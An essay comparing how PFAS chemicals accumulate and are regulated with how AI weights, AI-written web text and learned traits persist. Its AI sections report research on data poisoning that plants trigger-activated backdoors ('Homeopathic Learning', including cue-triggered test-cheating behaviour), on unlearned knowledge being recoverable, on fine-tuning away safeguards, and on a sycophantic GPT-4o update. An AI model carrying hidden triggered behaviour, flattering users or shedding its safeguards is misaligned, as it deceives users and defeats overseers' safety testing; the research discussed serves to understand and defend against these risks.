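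Manufacturers use PFAS because of this stability. A seal in a chemical plant has to withstand heat and acid, and a material that can do that will also withstand rain, sunlight and bacteria. Living things make only about 20 known compounds containing carbon and fluorine, none of them PFAS, so they have had little opportunity to evolve a way of breaking PFAS down. The toxicologist Linda Birnbaum, a former director of the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, said on a University of Chicago podcast that sunlight breaks down dioxins, which are long-lived pollutants, in about ten years, but that nobody has shown it breaks down PFAS. An incinerator can break PFAS down at about 1,200 degrees.

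Some chemists dispute that all PFAS are persistent. *The PFAS Conundrum* (Hanekamp, Bergkamp and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which bacteria and fungi degraded various PFAS, and a statement by the European Food Safety Authority that some degrade easily. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as breaking down. Bacteria can remove the weaker parts of a large PFAS molecule and leave a smaller one that still has its fluorine. Fluorotelomer alcohols, for example, turn into acids that are themselves PFAS and don't degrade further. EU law counts a chemical as persistent if its breakdown products are, but some other countries' laws do not. Cousins and colleagues say that a few PFAS do break down completely, but that these are rare.

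### The arithmetic of accumulation

A simple equation describes how the amount of a chemical in a body or a lake changes:

dC/dt = intake − kC

C is the amount present, dC/dt is how fast that amount changes, and k is the rate at which the chemical leaves or breaks down. The half-life is the time it takes for half of the chemical to disappear, and k = ln 2 / half-life, where ln 2 is about 0.693.

PFOA, a PFAS that manufacturers used in making Teflon, has a half-life in human blood of about 2.7 years, so its elimination rate, k, is about 0.257 per year. If exposure ends completely, the share left after ten years is e^(−0.257 × 10), or about 8 percent. If exposure continues at a steady rate, the amount in the blood rises until the body loses as much each year as it takes in. For PFOA, that amount is about 3.9 years' worth of intake.

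When k is close to zero, losses never catch up with releases, so the amount keeps growing as long as releases continue. The table compares two imaginary chemicals. A factory releases one tonne of each per year for 50 years, then either stops or cuts its releases by 90 percent.

| | Half-life of one year | No breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| After 50 years of releases | 1.4 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| Ten years after stopping | 1.4 kilograms | 50 tonnes |
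| Ten years after a 90% cut | 0.15 tonnes | 51 tonnes |

Cutting emissions by 90 percent reduces the amount of the first chemical in the environment by about 90 percent within ten years, but only slows the buildup of the second. A limit on emissions can therefore be adequate for an ordinary pollutant but inadequate for a persistent one.

Real PFAS differ slightly from the right-hand column. *Short-chain perfluoroalkyl acids* predicts that this family of PFAS will stay in the environment for decades to centuries, rather than forever. The amount in one place can also fall because the chemical moves elsewhere. For example, a river may become cleaner as its PFAS wash out to sea, where the amount then rises.

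### What happened in people's blood

The 2.7-year figure comes from Ronneby, a Swedish town where firefighting foam had contaminated part of the water supply. Researchers tested residents repeatedly after the town switched them to clean water. Half-lives averaged 3.4 years for PFOS, once common in stain repellents and firefighting foam, and 5.3 years for a related chemical, PFHxS, but they varied a good deal from person to person. Birnbaum puts the half-lives of some PFAS as high as five to ten years, compared with a couple of hours for a drug like aspirin.

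The best evidence that stopping production helps comes from PFOS. Its main manufacturer, 3M, announced in 2000 that it would stop making the chemical. In the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's national surveys, the average level of PFOS in blood fell by more than 85 percent, from about 30 nanograms per millilitre in 1999–2000 to about 4 in 2017–2018. People born after the decline have started life with much less of it in their blood.

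But PFOS is only one of many PFAS. Birnbaum describes a Swedish study that measured 61 PFAS in blood and compared them with the total amount of fluorine bound to carbon. In some people, the 61 accounted for only a little over 30 percent of that total. Some of the rest may come from medicines and pesticides, but an unknown part is PFAS that nobody tested for. Total exposure has therefore probably fallen less than the PFOS figures suggest, though we can't tell from the blood surveys how much less.

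The body also excretes PFOA and PFOS mostly unchanged, and some then reach sewage works that were not designed to remove them.

### The cost of getting them out

Wilmington, North Carolina, takes its drinking water from the Cape Fear River, downstream of a chemical plant formerly owned by DuPont and now by its offshoot Chemours. The city had to build a new treatment plant to remove the PFAS from a water system serving about 300,000 people. The filters work, but Birnbaum points out that used ones can end up in a landfill, which eventually leaks. She would prefer to recover the PFAS from the filters and supply them to the few users who can't do without them, so that nobody has to make more.

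In 2023, 3M agreed to pay $10.3 billion to help American water suppliers test for PFAS and remove them. That figure came from a negotiation, so it doesn't measure the full cost of the cleanup, and it doesn't cover polluted soil or rivers. PFAS cost between $50 and $1,000 a pound to buy, but Minnesota's pollution control agency estimated in 2023 that removing a pound from municipal wastewater and destroying it would cost between $2.7 million and $18 million.

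Most of that difference is due to dilution. A pound of PFAS in a drum is easy to handle, but removing the same pound from billions of litres of water requires treating all the water. Cousins and colleagues expect even a large clean-up to remove only part of the contamination. Birnbaum says the first step is to "turn off the pump", because otherwise the cleaning never ends.

### Is persistence enough to justify a ban?

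Regulators usually assess how toxic a chemical is and how much of it people are exposed to. Cousins and colleagues think regulators can skip the toxicity assessment for PFAS, because a chemical's persistence is reason enough to control it, even before anyone has proved that it does harm. They call this the P-sufficient approach, with P standing for persistence.

Cousins and colleagues argue that if a chemical does not break down, its concentration must rise for as long as it is released. Rising concentrations mean more exposure, and so a greater chance of harmful effects, including ones nobody has thought to look for. By the time scientists identify an effect, the chemical is widespread and very expensive to remove. Researchers have also studied only a small number of PFAS closely, and testing thousands of them one at a time would take far too long. When the paper was written, the EPA was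 running quick laboratory tests on 150.

Scheringer and Cousins (2026), in *Is Persistence a Hazard?*, add that estimates of the safe dose tend to fall as knowledge improves. The figures for PFOA in American drinking water are striking:

| Year | Type of limit | Nanograms per litre |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | West Virginia guideline | 150,000 |
| 2009 | EPA advisory | 400 |
| 2016 | EPA advisory | 70 |
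| 2024 | EPA legal limit | 4 |

The last figure is 37,500 times lower than the first, although the 2020 paper lists the West Virginia guideline as 100,000. The EPA's health goal is zero, but the agency set the legal limit at 4 because laboratories can measure that level reliably. The limit might have been lower with better instruments. However, PFOA is one of the most studied PFAS partly because it looked dangerous early on, so its history doesn't establish that the thousands of less-studied PFAS will turn out to be as harmful.

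Critics of the P-sufficient approach commonly object that sand, water and nitrogen are persistent too. Cousins and colleagues answer that PFAS are synthetic, that factories keep adding to them, and that living things can often absorb them. This is a good reason to treat PFAS differently from sand. But absorption by living things is a separate property from persistence, so by citing it they concede that persistence is not quite sufficient. Scheringer and Cousins come close to saying so when they write that the concern is persistence "in combination with adverse effects". They link the two by claiming that nearly every organic chemical, polymers aside, is toxic at some dose.

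That claim is plausible, but it leaves out how long a persistent chemical would take to reach a harmful concentration. If the concentration rises each year by a twentieth of the harmful level, people have 20 years to act. If it rises by a thousandth, they have a thousand years, and a ban is much less urgent. To tell these cases apart, regulators need at least a rough idea of how toxic the chemical is and how much is being released.

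Hanekamp and colleagues reject the approach altogether. They regard persistence as a chemical property that implies nothing about toxicity, and would require evidence that a substance both builds up in living things and harms them. No such evidence exists for most PFAS, and some, including certain fluoropolymers (plastics of the Teflon type), are probably of low concern to the people who use them. Cousins and colleagues accept this, but note that making those plastics can release other, more harmful PFAS.

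The critics also doubt some of the evidence of harm. European regulators rely heavily on signs that PFAS weaken children's response to vaccines. One of the studies measured antibodies in about 500 children at the ages of 7 and 13. According to Hanekamp and colleagues, the study found no important link between PFAS and diphtheria antibodies until the researchers left out 202 children whose antibodies had risen, and then only a small one for a single PFAS. Excluding those children biases the sample towards decline, so the criticism seems fair. But it applies to one result, and the European Food Safety Authority judged the immune effects robust partly because animal experiments supported them. Birnbaum considers the associations between PFAS and kidney and testicular cancer fairly strong.

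Another objection is that bans also carry risks. Hanekamp and colleagues quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks that the precautionary principle, applied consistently, would forbid both regulating and not regulating. A hospital that lost a reliable device because it contained PFAS would be worse off. But a mistaken ban is easier to correct than a mistaken approval. A government can lift a ban on a harmless PFAS, though people will have gone without some products in the meantime, but it can't get a harmful one back out of the groundwater. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can correct therefore favours the ban, at least for products that people can easily do without.

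### Replacing one PFAS with another

When a government restricts one chemical, manufacturers often switch to one with a similar structure that does the same job. If the replacement also turns out to be harmful, critics call the switch a regrettable substitution.

DuPont introduced GenX, the usual example of a substitute, to replace PFOA in making Teflon and similar plastics, but GenX is itself a PFAS. *Eco-Friendly Sample Preparation Trends for Exogenous Toxic Organic Compounds in Food* lists it among the replacements that have raised new toxicological concerns. Manufacturers have also turned to PFAS with shorter carbon chains, which usually leave the human body faster. According to *PFAS and One Health*, these last about as long in the environment as the older ones and move through it more easily. If a replacement PFAS has the same tiny k in the stock equation, the total keeps growing as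 before.

Chemical companies had made a similar switch earlier. *The Dose Makes the Poison* describes how they moved from persistent chlorine compounds to bromine compounds, often used as flame retardants, and how these also ended up on the list of persistent pollutants.

### Banning the class and keeping the essential uses

One remedy is to regulate all PFAS together, so that a manufacturer can't escape a ban by changing a few atoms. Cousins and colleagues favour this because nearly all PFAS are persistent. Hanekamp and colleagues reply that a government isn't entitled to ban a substance just because it could replace a banned one, and that any substitute might prove regrettable. They are right to worry about substitutes from outside the class. Fire services are adopting fluorine-free foams, for example, but *Toxicological, Chemical, Social, and Economic Challenges Associated with PFAS* reports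 that research on the toxicity of these foams has barely begun. A class-wide ban would still rule out replacements already known to persist.

The other remedy is to allow only essential uses, an idea Birnbaum traces to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on CFCs, and applies to PFAS. Manufacturers would leave PFAS out of products where people don't really need them, such as stain-proof clothes. If the function matters but there is another way to achieve it, they would switch to that. If there is no alternative, as may be true of some medicines and computer chips, they would keep using PFAS while they look for one. By 2020 Denmark had already banned PFAS in paper and board for food packaging, and international ski competitions had banned fluorinated wax.

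Hanekamp and colleagues object that the value of many chemicals became clear only after long use, so a test of what is essential would require regulators to know everything in advance. This worry is reasonable for new chemicals but much weaker for ski wax, whose benefits are already well known.

The European Union is close to adopting both remedies. Five countries proposed a general restriction in 2023, which would cover around 14,000 chemicals, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*. In March 2026, the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee concluded that existing rules were insufficient and that any exemptions should come with conditions, such as a plan for managing PFAS at each site and reports on emissions. The agency's economic committee, which had supported targeted exemptions in its draft, adopted its final opinion on November 19, 2026,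 according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The restriction is not yet law, but legislation is expected in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026).

Opponents may still challenge it, because EU law requires an "unacceptable risk", and Hanekamp and colleagues argue that persistence without evidence of harm does not amount to one. Enforcement is another weakness. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) found that a third of member states do not check compliance with the PFAS restrictions already in their chemicals law. *EU packaging regulation enters into force* (Houba, 2026) reports that a narrower EU rule, on PFAS in packaging that touches food, took effect in August 2026.

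The United States has mostly regulated PFAS in drinking water a few at a time. The EPA's 2023 proposal covered six, with separate limits for PFOA and PFOS and a combined limit for the other four. In March 2026, Scheringer and Cousins still gave the national limit for PFOA and PFOS as 4 nanograms per litre. Such limits protect people who drink the water, but water suppliers must remove PFAS that others released, and the limits do not stop anyone from making more.

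### What the same pattern would require elsewhere

For another technology to accumulate as PFAS have, people would have to keep releasing something that hardly breaks down, spreads widely and costs far more to remove than to release. If it broke down within a year or two, stopping the releases would solve most of the problem, as with the first chemical in the table. If it stayed in one place, someone could dig it up. Something that met all these conditions would build up, but it would not necessarily do harm.

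## What remains after an AI model is released or withdrawn

AI leaves behind three things that might accumulate as PFAS have: model weights, the text models write, and the traits a model picks up in training. They meet the four conditions for accumulation to very different degrees.

| | PFAS | Published weights | AI text on the web | Traits inside a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Continues | Continues | Continues, and is speeding up | Happens whenever someone trains a model on bad data |
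| Breakdown | Decades to centuries | None, but people lose interest in old models | Owners change or delete pages, while archives keep copies | None unless someone retrains the model |
| Spread | Through water, air and food | To anyone who copies the file | Across the web, mostly on little-known sites | With copies of the model and models built on it |
| Removal | Possible in places, at great cost | Impossible once strangers have copies | Possible for a training set, with mistakes | Difficult, unless the developer starts again |

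### Taking back a hosted model

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which it hosted for ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update had made the model overly flattering or agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. That night they reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

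The update had also encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled users' anger, and restoring the old version couldn't undo what people had already done as a result. Otherwise the episode looks nothing like PFAS contamination, because nobody outside OpenAI could run the update once the company had replaced it.

OpenAI could act quickly because it controlled every copy and already had a better version to go back to. The driverless taxi company Waymo also controls every copy of its software, since it owns all its cars, but it did not always have a better version ready. In May 2026 it recalled software that could let a car drive into standing water on faster roads. According to *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo had restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it developed a remedy.

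A second fault was harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed some of its procedures, and then lifted the restrictions. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on June 8 to recall the software. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo was still working on the remedy when it reported the recall on June 12. Waymo, which had no car owners or dealers to notify, released new software within days, and all the driverless cars had it by June 29.

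The new software evidently did not solve the problem completely. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. Waymo says none caused a collision or an injury. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide. Days after the ban, it issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One was for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had corrected before filing. For the closed lanes, its only remedy at the end of November was to keep the cars off freeways.

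A company that controls every copy of its software can stop a dangerous use within days, even if finding a repair takes months. Going back to older software would probably not have helped Waymo, because the older software had the same fault. But Waymo's cars leave nothing behind on the freeway once they stop driving there, unlike a closed PFAS factory, whose chemicals remain in the river.

Companies also withdraw hosted models that have nothing wrong with them, usually to replace them with newer ones. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that the typical life of a hosted model has fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12 months. OpenAI scheduled six well-known models, including GPT-4 and o1, to shut down on October 23, 2026. Every request to a retired model fails, whereas a programmer can keep using a software library after its makers abandon it.

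When an AI model is withdrawn, other researchers can no longer repeat the studies that used it. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6 percent of them, the model's confirmed retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication. In 256 cases, the model had already been retired when the paper came out. PFAS cause the opposite problem, because they remain in the environment for too long.

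### Copies that nobody can recall

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of a model called gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with the GPT-4o update. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If it had turned out to have a serious fault, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it but could not have disabled the copies people had already downloaded.

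*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removing a model from a website that hosts it for download as a significant barrier to casual misuse, because many people will not look for a copy elsewhere. Determined people can still find one if somebody has saved or reposted it. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it.

The developer also can no longer monitor the model directly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes some partial remedies. A developer can build an identifying signal into a model so that investigators can recognise its output or trace models derived from it, though such signals are harder to preserve when other people can alter the weights. The developer can also monitor how people abuse its hosted models and assume that they abuse the published ones in similar ways. PFAS are easier to trace, because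 a laboratory can test a river for a known PFAS without the polluter's help.

Model weights do no damage unless someone runs them, so the harm from a released model depends on how people use their copies. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. People have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious. The freedom to copy and modify weights also helps safety research. Outsiders could study DeepSeek's R1, a model close to the best of its time, without asking permission.

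*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) also provides some evidence about how long published models stay in service. It tracked internet-accessible servers running Ollama, a program people use to run open-weight models on their own machines, and found 26,087 different model names over 362 days. Half of the names appeared on 18 days or fewer, and about a tenth on a single day. But Llama 3, which Meta published in 2024, and Mistral, another older model, appeared on 360 of the 362 days. The researchers think some server owners install a popular model and leave it alone.

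These counts are only a rough guide to persistence. Each count includes every day a model's name appeared on at least one server, so a count of 360 days does not imply heavy use. A model can also disappear from every visible server and still be on thousands of hard disks. Still, the pattern suggests that most published models fall out of use quickly and a few popular ones stay in use for years.

### Do old weights become harmless?

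The case for not worrying about old weights is that people stop using them. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 language models through more than 108,000 scientific papers that cited them. Trišović counted a paper only if its authors had used the model in their research, and defined a model's lifespan as the time its use stayed above half its peak. With each successive year of release, the lifespan was 23 percent shorter:

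lifespan of a model released n years later = 0.77ⁿ × lifespan of the earlier model

A model released three years after another would last about 46 percent as long. Models from 2019 peaked after about four years, and those from 2023 after about a year and a half.

The study leaves out models whose use was still rising, which could make recent models look shorter-lived than they are. However, the trend held when Trišović included only models above a minimum age. A more serious limitation is that scientists want the best model they can get, while a criminal may be content with an old one that has no safeguards and works well enough.

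Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, gives the best reason to keep worrying. A model that can help a novice attack a power grid remains just as able to do so even if a better model comes out the next year. The ability also gets cheaper. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

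Some people reply that defenders will always have newer models than attackers and can use them to block anything the old ones can do. Toner thinks this will partly work in some cases. It seems more promising for computers than for biology. A model that is good at exploiting one flaw in a program is much less useful after everyone has installed the patch. Instructions for making a dangerous virus stay useful until people have developed, manufactured and distributed a vaccine or treatment. Old weights may even become more dangerous. Toner worries that someone will discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, a risk that has no parallel in PFAS.

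AI models also accumulate differently from persistent chemicals. Every tonne of PFAS adds to the concentration in the environment, but a second copy of a model only gives another person access to the same capabilities. Once a stronger open model is available, an older and weaker one adds little to the danger. Counting the models on Hugging Face therefore overstates how much the risk has grown. The better measure is what the most capable published model can do. That level rises with each stronger release, and developers and governments can only prepare for it because they can't lower it again.

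### Text that models write and learn from

Writers have compared AI-written text to pollution since the early days of ChatGPT. Making Science Public's *Hunting for AI metaphors* lists several examples, including the linguist Emily Bender's description of such text as an oil spill into the information ecosystem. Unlike an oil spill, which has a single source and eventually ends, AI text comes continuously from millions of people, many of whom find it useful.

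One fear is that AI text will ruin the models trained on it, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose that one in 100 texts mentions a certain rare bird. A model learns this proportion perfectly and writes 100 new texts. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happens, and the next model learns only from those 100 texts, it will never have come across the bird. If some of the texts do mention the bird, those mentions can still disappear in the same way in the next generation. Rare things disappear first, and the texts become more and more alike. Real models also learn imperfectly, so each adds its own mistakes to the ones it inherits.

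In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that language models can deteriorate when trained on text written by earlier models. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, fine-tuned another copy on that text, and repeated the process. When they prompted the models with a passage about medieval church buildings, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original articles in each round.

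Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that the experiment had an unrealistic feature. Developers don't throw away their old data whenever they train a new model. The researchers compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. For linear regression, a simple statistical method, they could work out the error of the nth model exactly:

replacing the data: n × the first model's error

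adding to the data: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × the first model's error

By the tenth generation, the error is ten times as large if new data replaces the old each time, but only about 1.55 times as large if the data accumulates, even though only a tenth of the accumulated data is real by then. With accumulation, the error can never exceed 1.64 times the original. Experiments with small language models and image models gave a similar result. Keeping the original data therefore seems to prevent collapse, at least if a developer can keep training on a growing dataset.

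These results date from a time when the web contained much less AI text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages in the last snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

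The researchers corrected for the AI detectors' mistakes. They used pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, to estimate how often a detector wrongly flags human writing, and texts of known origin to estimate how often it misses AI writing. The count includes pages that a person wrote and AI edited, so the share of the web that AI wrote may be less than a quarter.

The growth is very uneven. AI text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages from the few hundred sites most central to the web's network of links, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. It appeared on 27.5 percent of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. The two least central groups of sites accounted for almost four-fifths of the total increase. Someone who mostly reads well-known sites will therefore see less AI text than the average suggests, and training data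 that favours such sites will also contain less of it.

In one way, AI text accumulates like a persistent chemical. Visokay and colleagues cite a count by Graphite in which AI's share of newly published English articles stayed about the same from early 2025 to early 2026. Even when that share is level, AI's share of all articles keeps rising until it matches its share of new ones. PFAS likewise kept building up when factories released the same amount every year.

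The parallel is weaker for removal. A developer has to clean only the copy of the web used for training, not the web itself. Old snapshots of Common Crawl are still available, and those from before 2022 contain almost no AI text. There is no similar reserve of clean river water. But those snapshots don't cover anything that has happened since, and newer pages are hard to sort. One of the detectors that Visokay and colleagues tried caught only about 15 percent of the AI text in languages other than English, so they used it only on English pages. Their statistical correction works for estimating the share of AI text across millions of pages, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to keep a particular page.

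The effect of this text on new models is less clear. Visokay and colleagues measured web pages and did not train models on them. They expect earlier models to influence the style and conventions of later ones, which is a milder prediction than collapse. Models became much more capable while the share of AI pages rose from almost nothing to a quarter. AI text at this level has therefore not stopped progress, though models might have improved faster without it. The share of AI pages also does not measure harm, since an accurate page translated by AI may only benefit readers and models.

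### Knowledge that is hard to remove

A model can also retain things that its developer wishes it had not learned. Casper and colleagues report that a model's knowledge is difficult to remove, or even to change very much. Some developers have tried unlearning, which is further training meant to make a finished model lose certain facts or skills.

In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether unlearning erases knowledge or merely makes it harder to reach. They applied several unlearning methods, then retrained the models on some of the supposedly lost facts. When tested on other lost facts, which nobody could have guessed from the first group, the models recovered 88 percent of their accuracy from before the unlearning. Most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Newer methods may do better, but a developer who publishes a model has to assume that somebody will try such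 retraining.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems more effective. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions evidence that this protects open-weight models more robustly. Casper and colleagues cite one team whose filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training, though the filter also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering worked best when developers removed an entire field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow scientific topics and simple tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. It is also unclear how to filter out knowledge of attacking computers without losing knowledge of defending them.

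The economics are similar to those of PFAS, where preventing a release costs far less than cleaning it up. A developer who discovers bad data only after a long training run may have to retrain the model from scratch. That is expensive, but unlike cleaning up a river, it can remove the problem completely if the developer has found all the bad data and nobody else has the old model. Once the weights are public, the unwanted knowledge lasts as long as the copies do, and anyone who builds a product on those weights inherits it.

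### When dilution makes things worse

Adding clean training data sometimes weakens the effect of bad data, much as clean water dilutes a pollutant. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that it can also strengthen the effect. They studied poisoned data, meaning examples prepared to give a model a particular trait. Some of these examples had little or no effect by themselves, but after the researchers added clean examples of the same kind, the model acquired a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain cue.

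In a harmless demonstration, the trait was answering in German and the cue was the name Michael. As in the owl experiment, the poisoned examples were only lists of numbers, here written by a model instructed to answer in German. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included many clean lists, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

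The researchers suggest a simple explanation. The cue and the task always appear together in the poisoned data, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with the trait. Training tends to connect the trait with the task, so the trait doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without the cue or the trait, which shows that the trait goes with the cue rather than the task.

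The effect also occurred, though more weakly, with harmful behaviour of the kind studied in the earlier work on conditional misalignment. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tests. With the cue in the prompt, 6.7 percent of the model's answers were misaligned after training on the poisoned examples alone, and 15.7 percent when the training also included clean examples. The rate before this training was about 7 percent. With an ordinary prompt, adding clean data made no difference, so a routine safety test would have missed the change.

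The language models were small. Unrelated training data weakened the effect, which also required a minimum amount of poisoned data. In one run, a different model learned the trait from a large amount of poisoned data, without any clean data. These results don't show that clean data is generally dangerous.

Even so, the finding complicates any attempt to regulate training data the way governments regulate drinking water. The American limit for PFOA is a concentration, which makes sense because less PFOA in the water means a smaller dose. The harm from bad training data doesn't depend on its amount in such a fixed way. The same examples can be almost harmless in one training set and create a backdoor in another. An inspector who tests a suspicious file by itself, or checks only that bad data is a small share of the total, could therefore approve a harmful training set. Testing the finished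 model is safer, but it can still miss a backdoor if the testers don't know the cue that triggers it.

### Could AI have class-wide rules or an essential-use test?

A class-wide rule for AI, like the one proposed for PFAS, would have to rest on a feature that developers can't easily change. A model's abilities would be a better basis than its name or size, because developers can release the same abilities under another name or in a smaller model.

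Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed something close to this. In their paper on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, they also argue for keeping any AI that could cause a catastrophe away from malicious people. As Toner describes the plan, governments would track advanced chips, companies would guard their models' weights, and models would have safeguards against helping with attacks. The plan would cover a whole class of models, however their developers had built them.

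Toner objects that the class would keep getting easier to join. If making a nuclear bomb took less uranium each year, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people. Rules against a fixed level of AI ability would likewise have to cover more and more people, and would become more intrusive and less effective. PFAS regulators face less of this problem because making the chemicals still takes a chemical plant.

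Toner would use a delay instead of a permanent ban. She calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the first widely available one an "adaptation buffer", in which hospitals, power companies and others can prepare. Toner supports modest measures to lengthen it, such as keeping the most advanced models private at first, but admits that it may be too short. Casper and colleagues discuss a related idea, staged deployment, in which a developer gives people partial access and watches how they use the model before publishing the weights. Staged deployment follows Collingridge's advice because it delays publication of the weights, the only irreversible step.

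An essential-use test is harder to transfer to AI. It works for ski wax because regulators know what the product is for. A general AI model has thousands of uses, most of which its developer never planned, and a regulator can't sort them into essential and inessential before release. The provider of a hosted model can at least forbid some uses and monitor customers, but once a model's weights are published, allowing one use in practice allows them all.

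The test makes more sense for narrower decisions. A regulator could ask whether a general chatbot needs detailed knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous. Most users would never miss it, and the few laboratories that need it could use a separate hosted model. The evidence on filtering entire fields suggests removing such knowledge is technically possible for some subjects, but probably not for computer security, where defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

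A regulator could also ask whether a model's purpose requires publishing its weights. Biomedical researchers have a good argument that theirs does, because they need the model to still exist when someone wants to repeat a study. But publishing the weights also makes them available to everyone else. For a model with dangerous abilities, the developer could instead give research institutions private copies under contract and promise not to withdraw them. Researchers could then repeat studies, though each institution would have to keep its copy from leaking.

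## Hidden evidence and slow detection, in PFAS and in AI

A government can restrict a chemical, and a company can withdraw a model, only after someone discovers that it does harm. With PFAS this took about half a century, partly because the manufacturers withheld evidence and partly because some of the evidence did not exist until researchers had tested tens of thousands of people. A disclosure law can reveal only the results a company already has, so anyone who expects a similar delay with AI should specify which of these causes they expect.

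### What DuPont and 3M knew

Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, compared 39 internal documents from the manufacturers, dated between 1961 and 2006, with the scientific research published at the time. Many of the documents concern PFOA, which 3M made for DuPont and both companies called C8.

| Year | What DuPont knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Chemicals used with Teflon enlarged rats' livers at low doses | Advised staff, in a confidential report, to handle them "with extreme care" |
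| 1970 | C8 was "highly toxic when inhaled" | Did not publish |
| 1979 | Two dogs died after a single dose of a C8 salt | Did not publish |
| 1981 | Two of eight babies born to exposed workers had eye defects | Moved women away from C8 and told employees it knew of no evidence that C8 caused birth defects |
| 1990 | Its laboratory linked C8 to testicular tumours in rats | Drafted a press release in 1991 that denied any known ill effects in people at the levels detected |
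| 1994 | C8 had a half-life of 1.5 to 3 years in human blood, and a 3M plant had reported a possible rise in prostate cancer | Suggested internally that it evaluate less toxic substitutes |

DuPont also dismissed one worrying finding by choosing a more permissive definition of normal. In 1978 its occupational physician reported that raised liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage, were nearly four times as common among employees who worked near Teflon as among those who worked elsewhere. Two outside laboratories repeated the tests and found the same trend, but they defined the normal range differently. DuPont adopted the more permissive range, which made most of the worrying results normal, and decided that there was no conclusive evidence of a work-related problem.

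American law already required companies to tell the EPA about substantial risks from their chemicals. The EPA took action against DuPont in 2004 for failing to do so, and DuPont settled for $10.25 million plus $6.2 million for environmental projects. This was then the largest civil penalty under American environmental law, but it was less than 2 percent of the $1 billion a year DuPont was earning from products made with PFOA. A duty to disclose is weak if nobody outside the company can check and the penalty is this small.

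Gaber and colleagues conclude that the companies relied more on silence than on manufacturing doubt, the tactic for which the tobacco industry is known. The documents support this, but they are a small collection that Rob Bilott obtained through his lawsuits against DuPont, and a lawyer seeking damages will look hardest for papers that help the case. The claim that the companies knew about the toxicity forty years before the public health community is also overstated. 3M's medical director published a study of fluorochemicals in workers' blood in 1980. Other researchers published animal studies in the 1980s showing liver damage and tumours, and some warned that PFOA might be a severe health risk. The case for concealment is strongest for the findings about workers and their children, which outsiders could not obtain.

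Two affected babies out of eight is alarming, but eight pregnancies are too few to establish a cause, and scientists who later studied a much larger population found no probable link between PFOA (C8) and birth defects. DuPont's employees could still have used the early findings to decide whether to keep working with the chemical.

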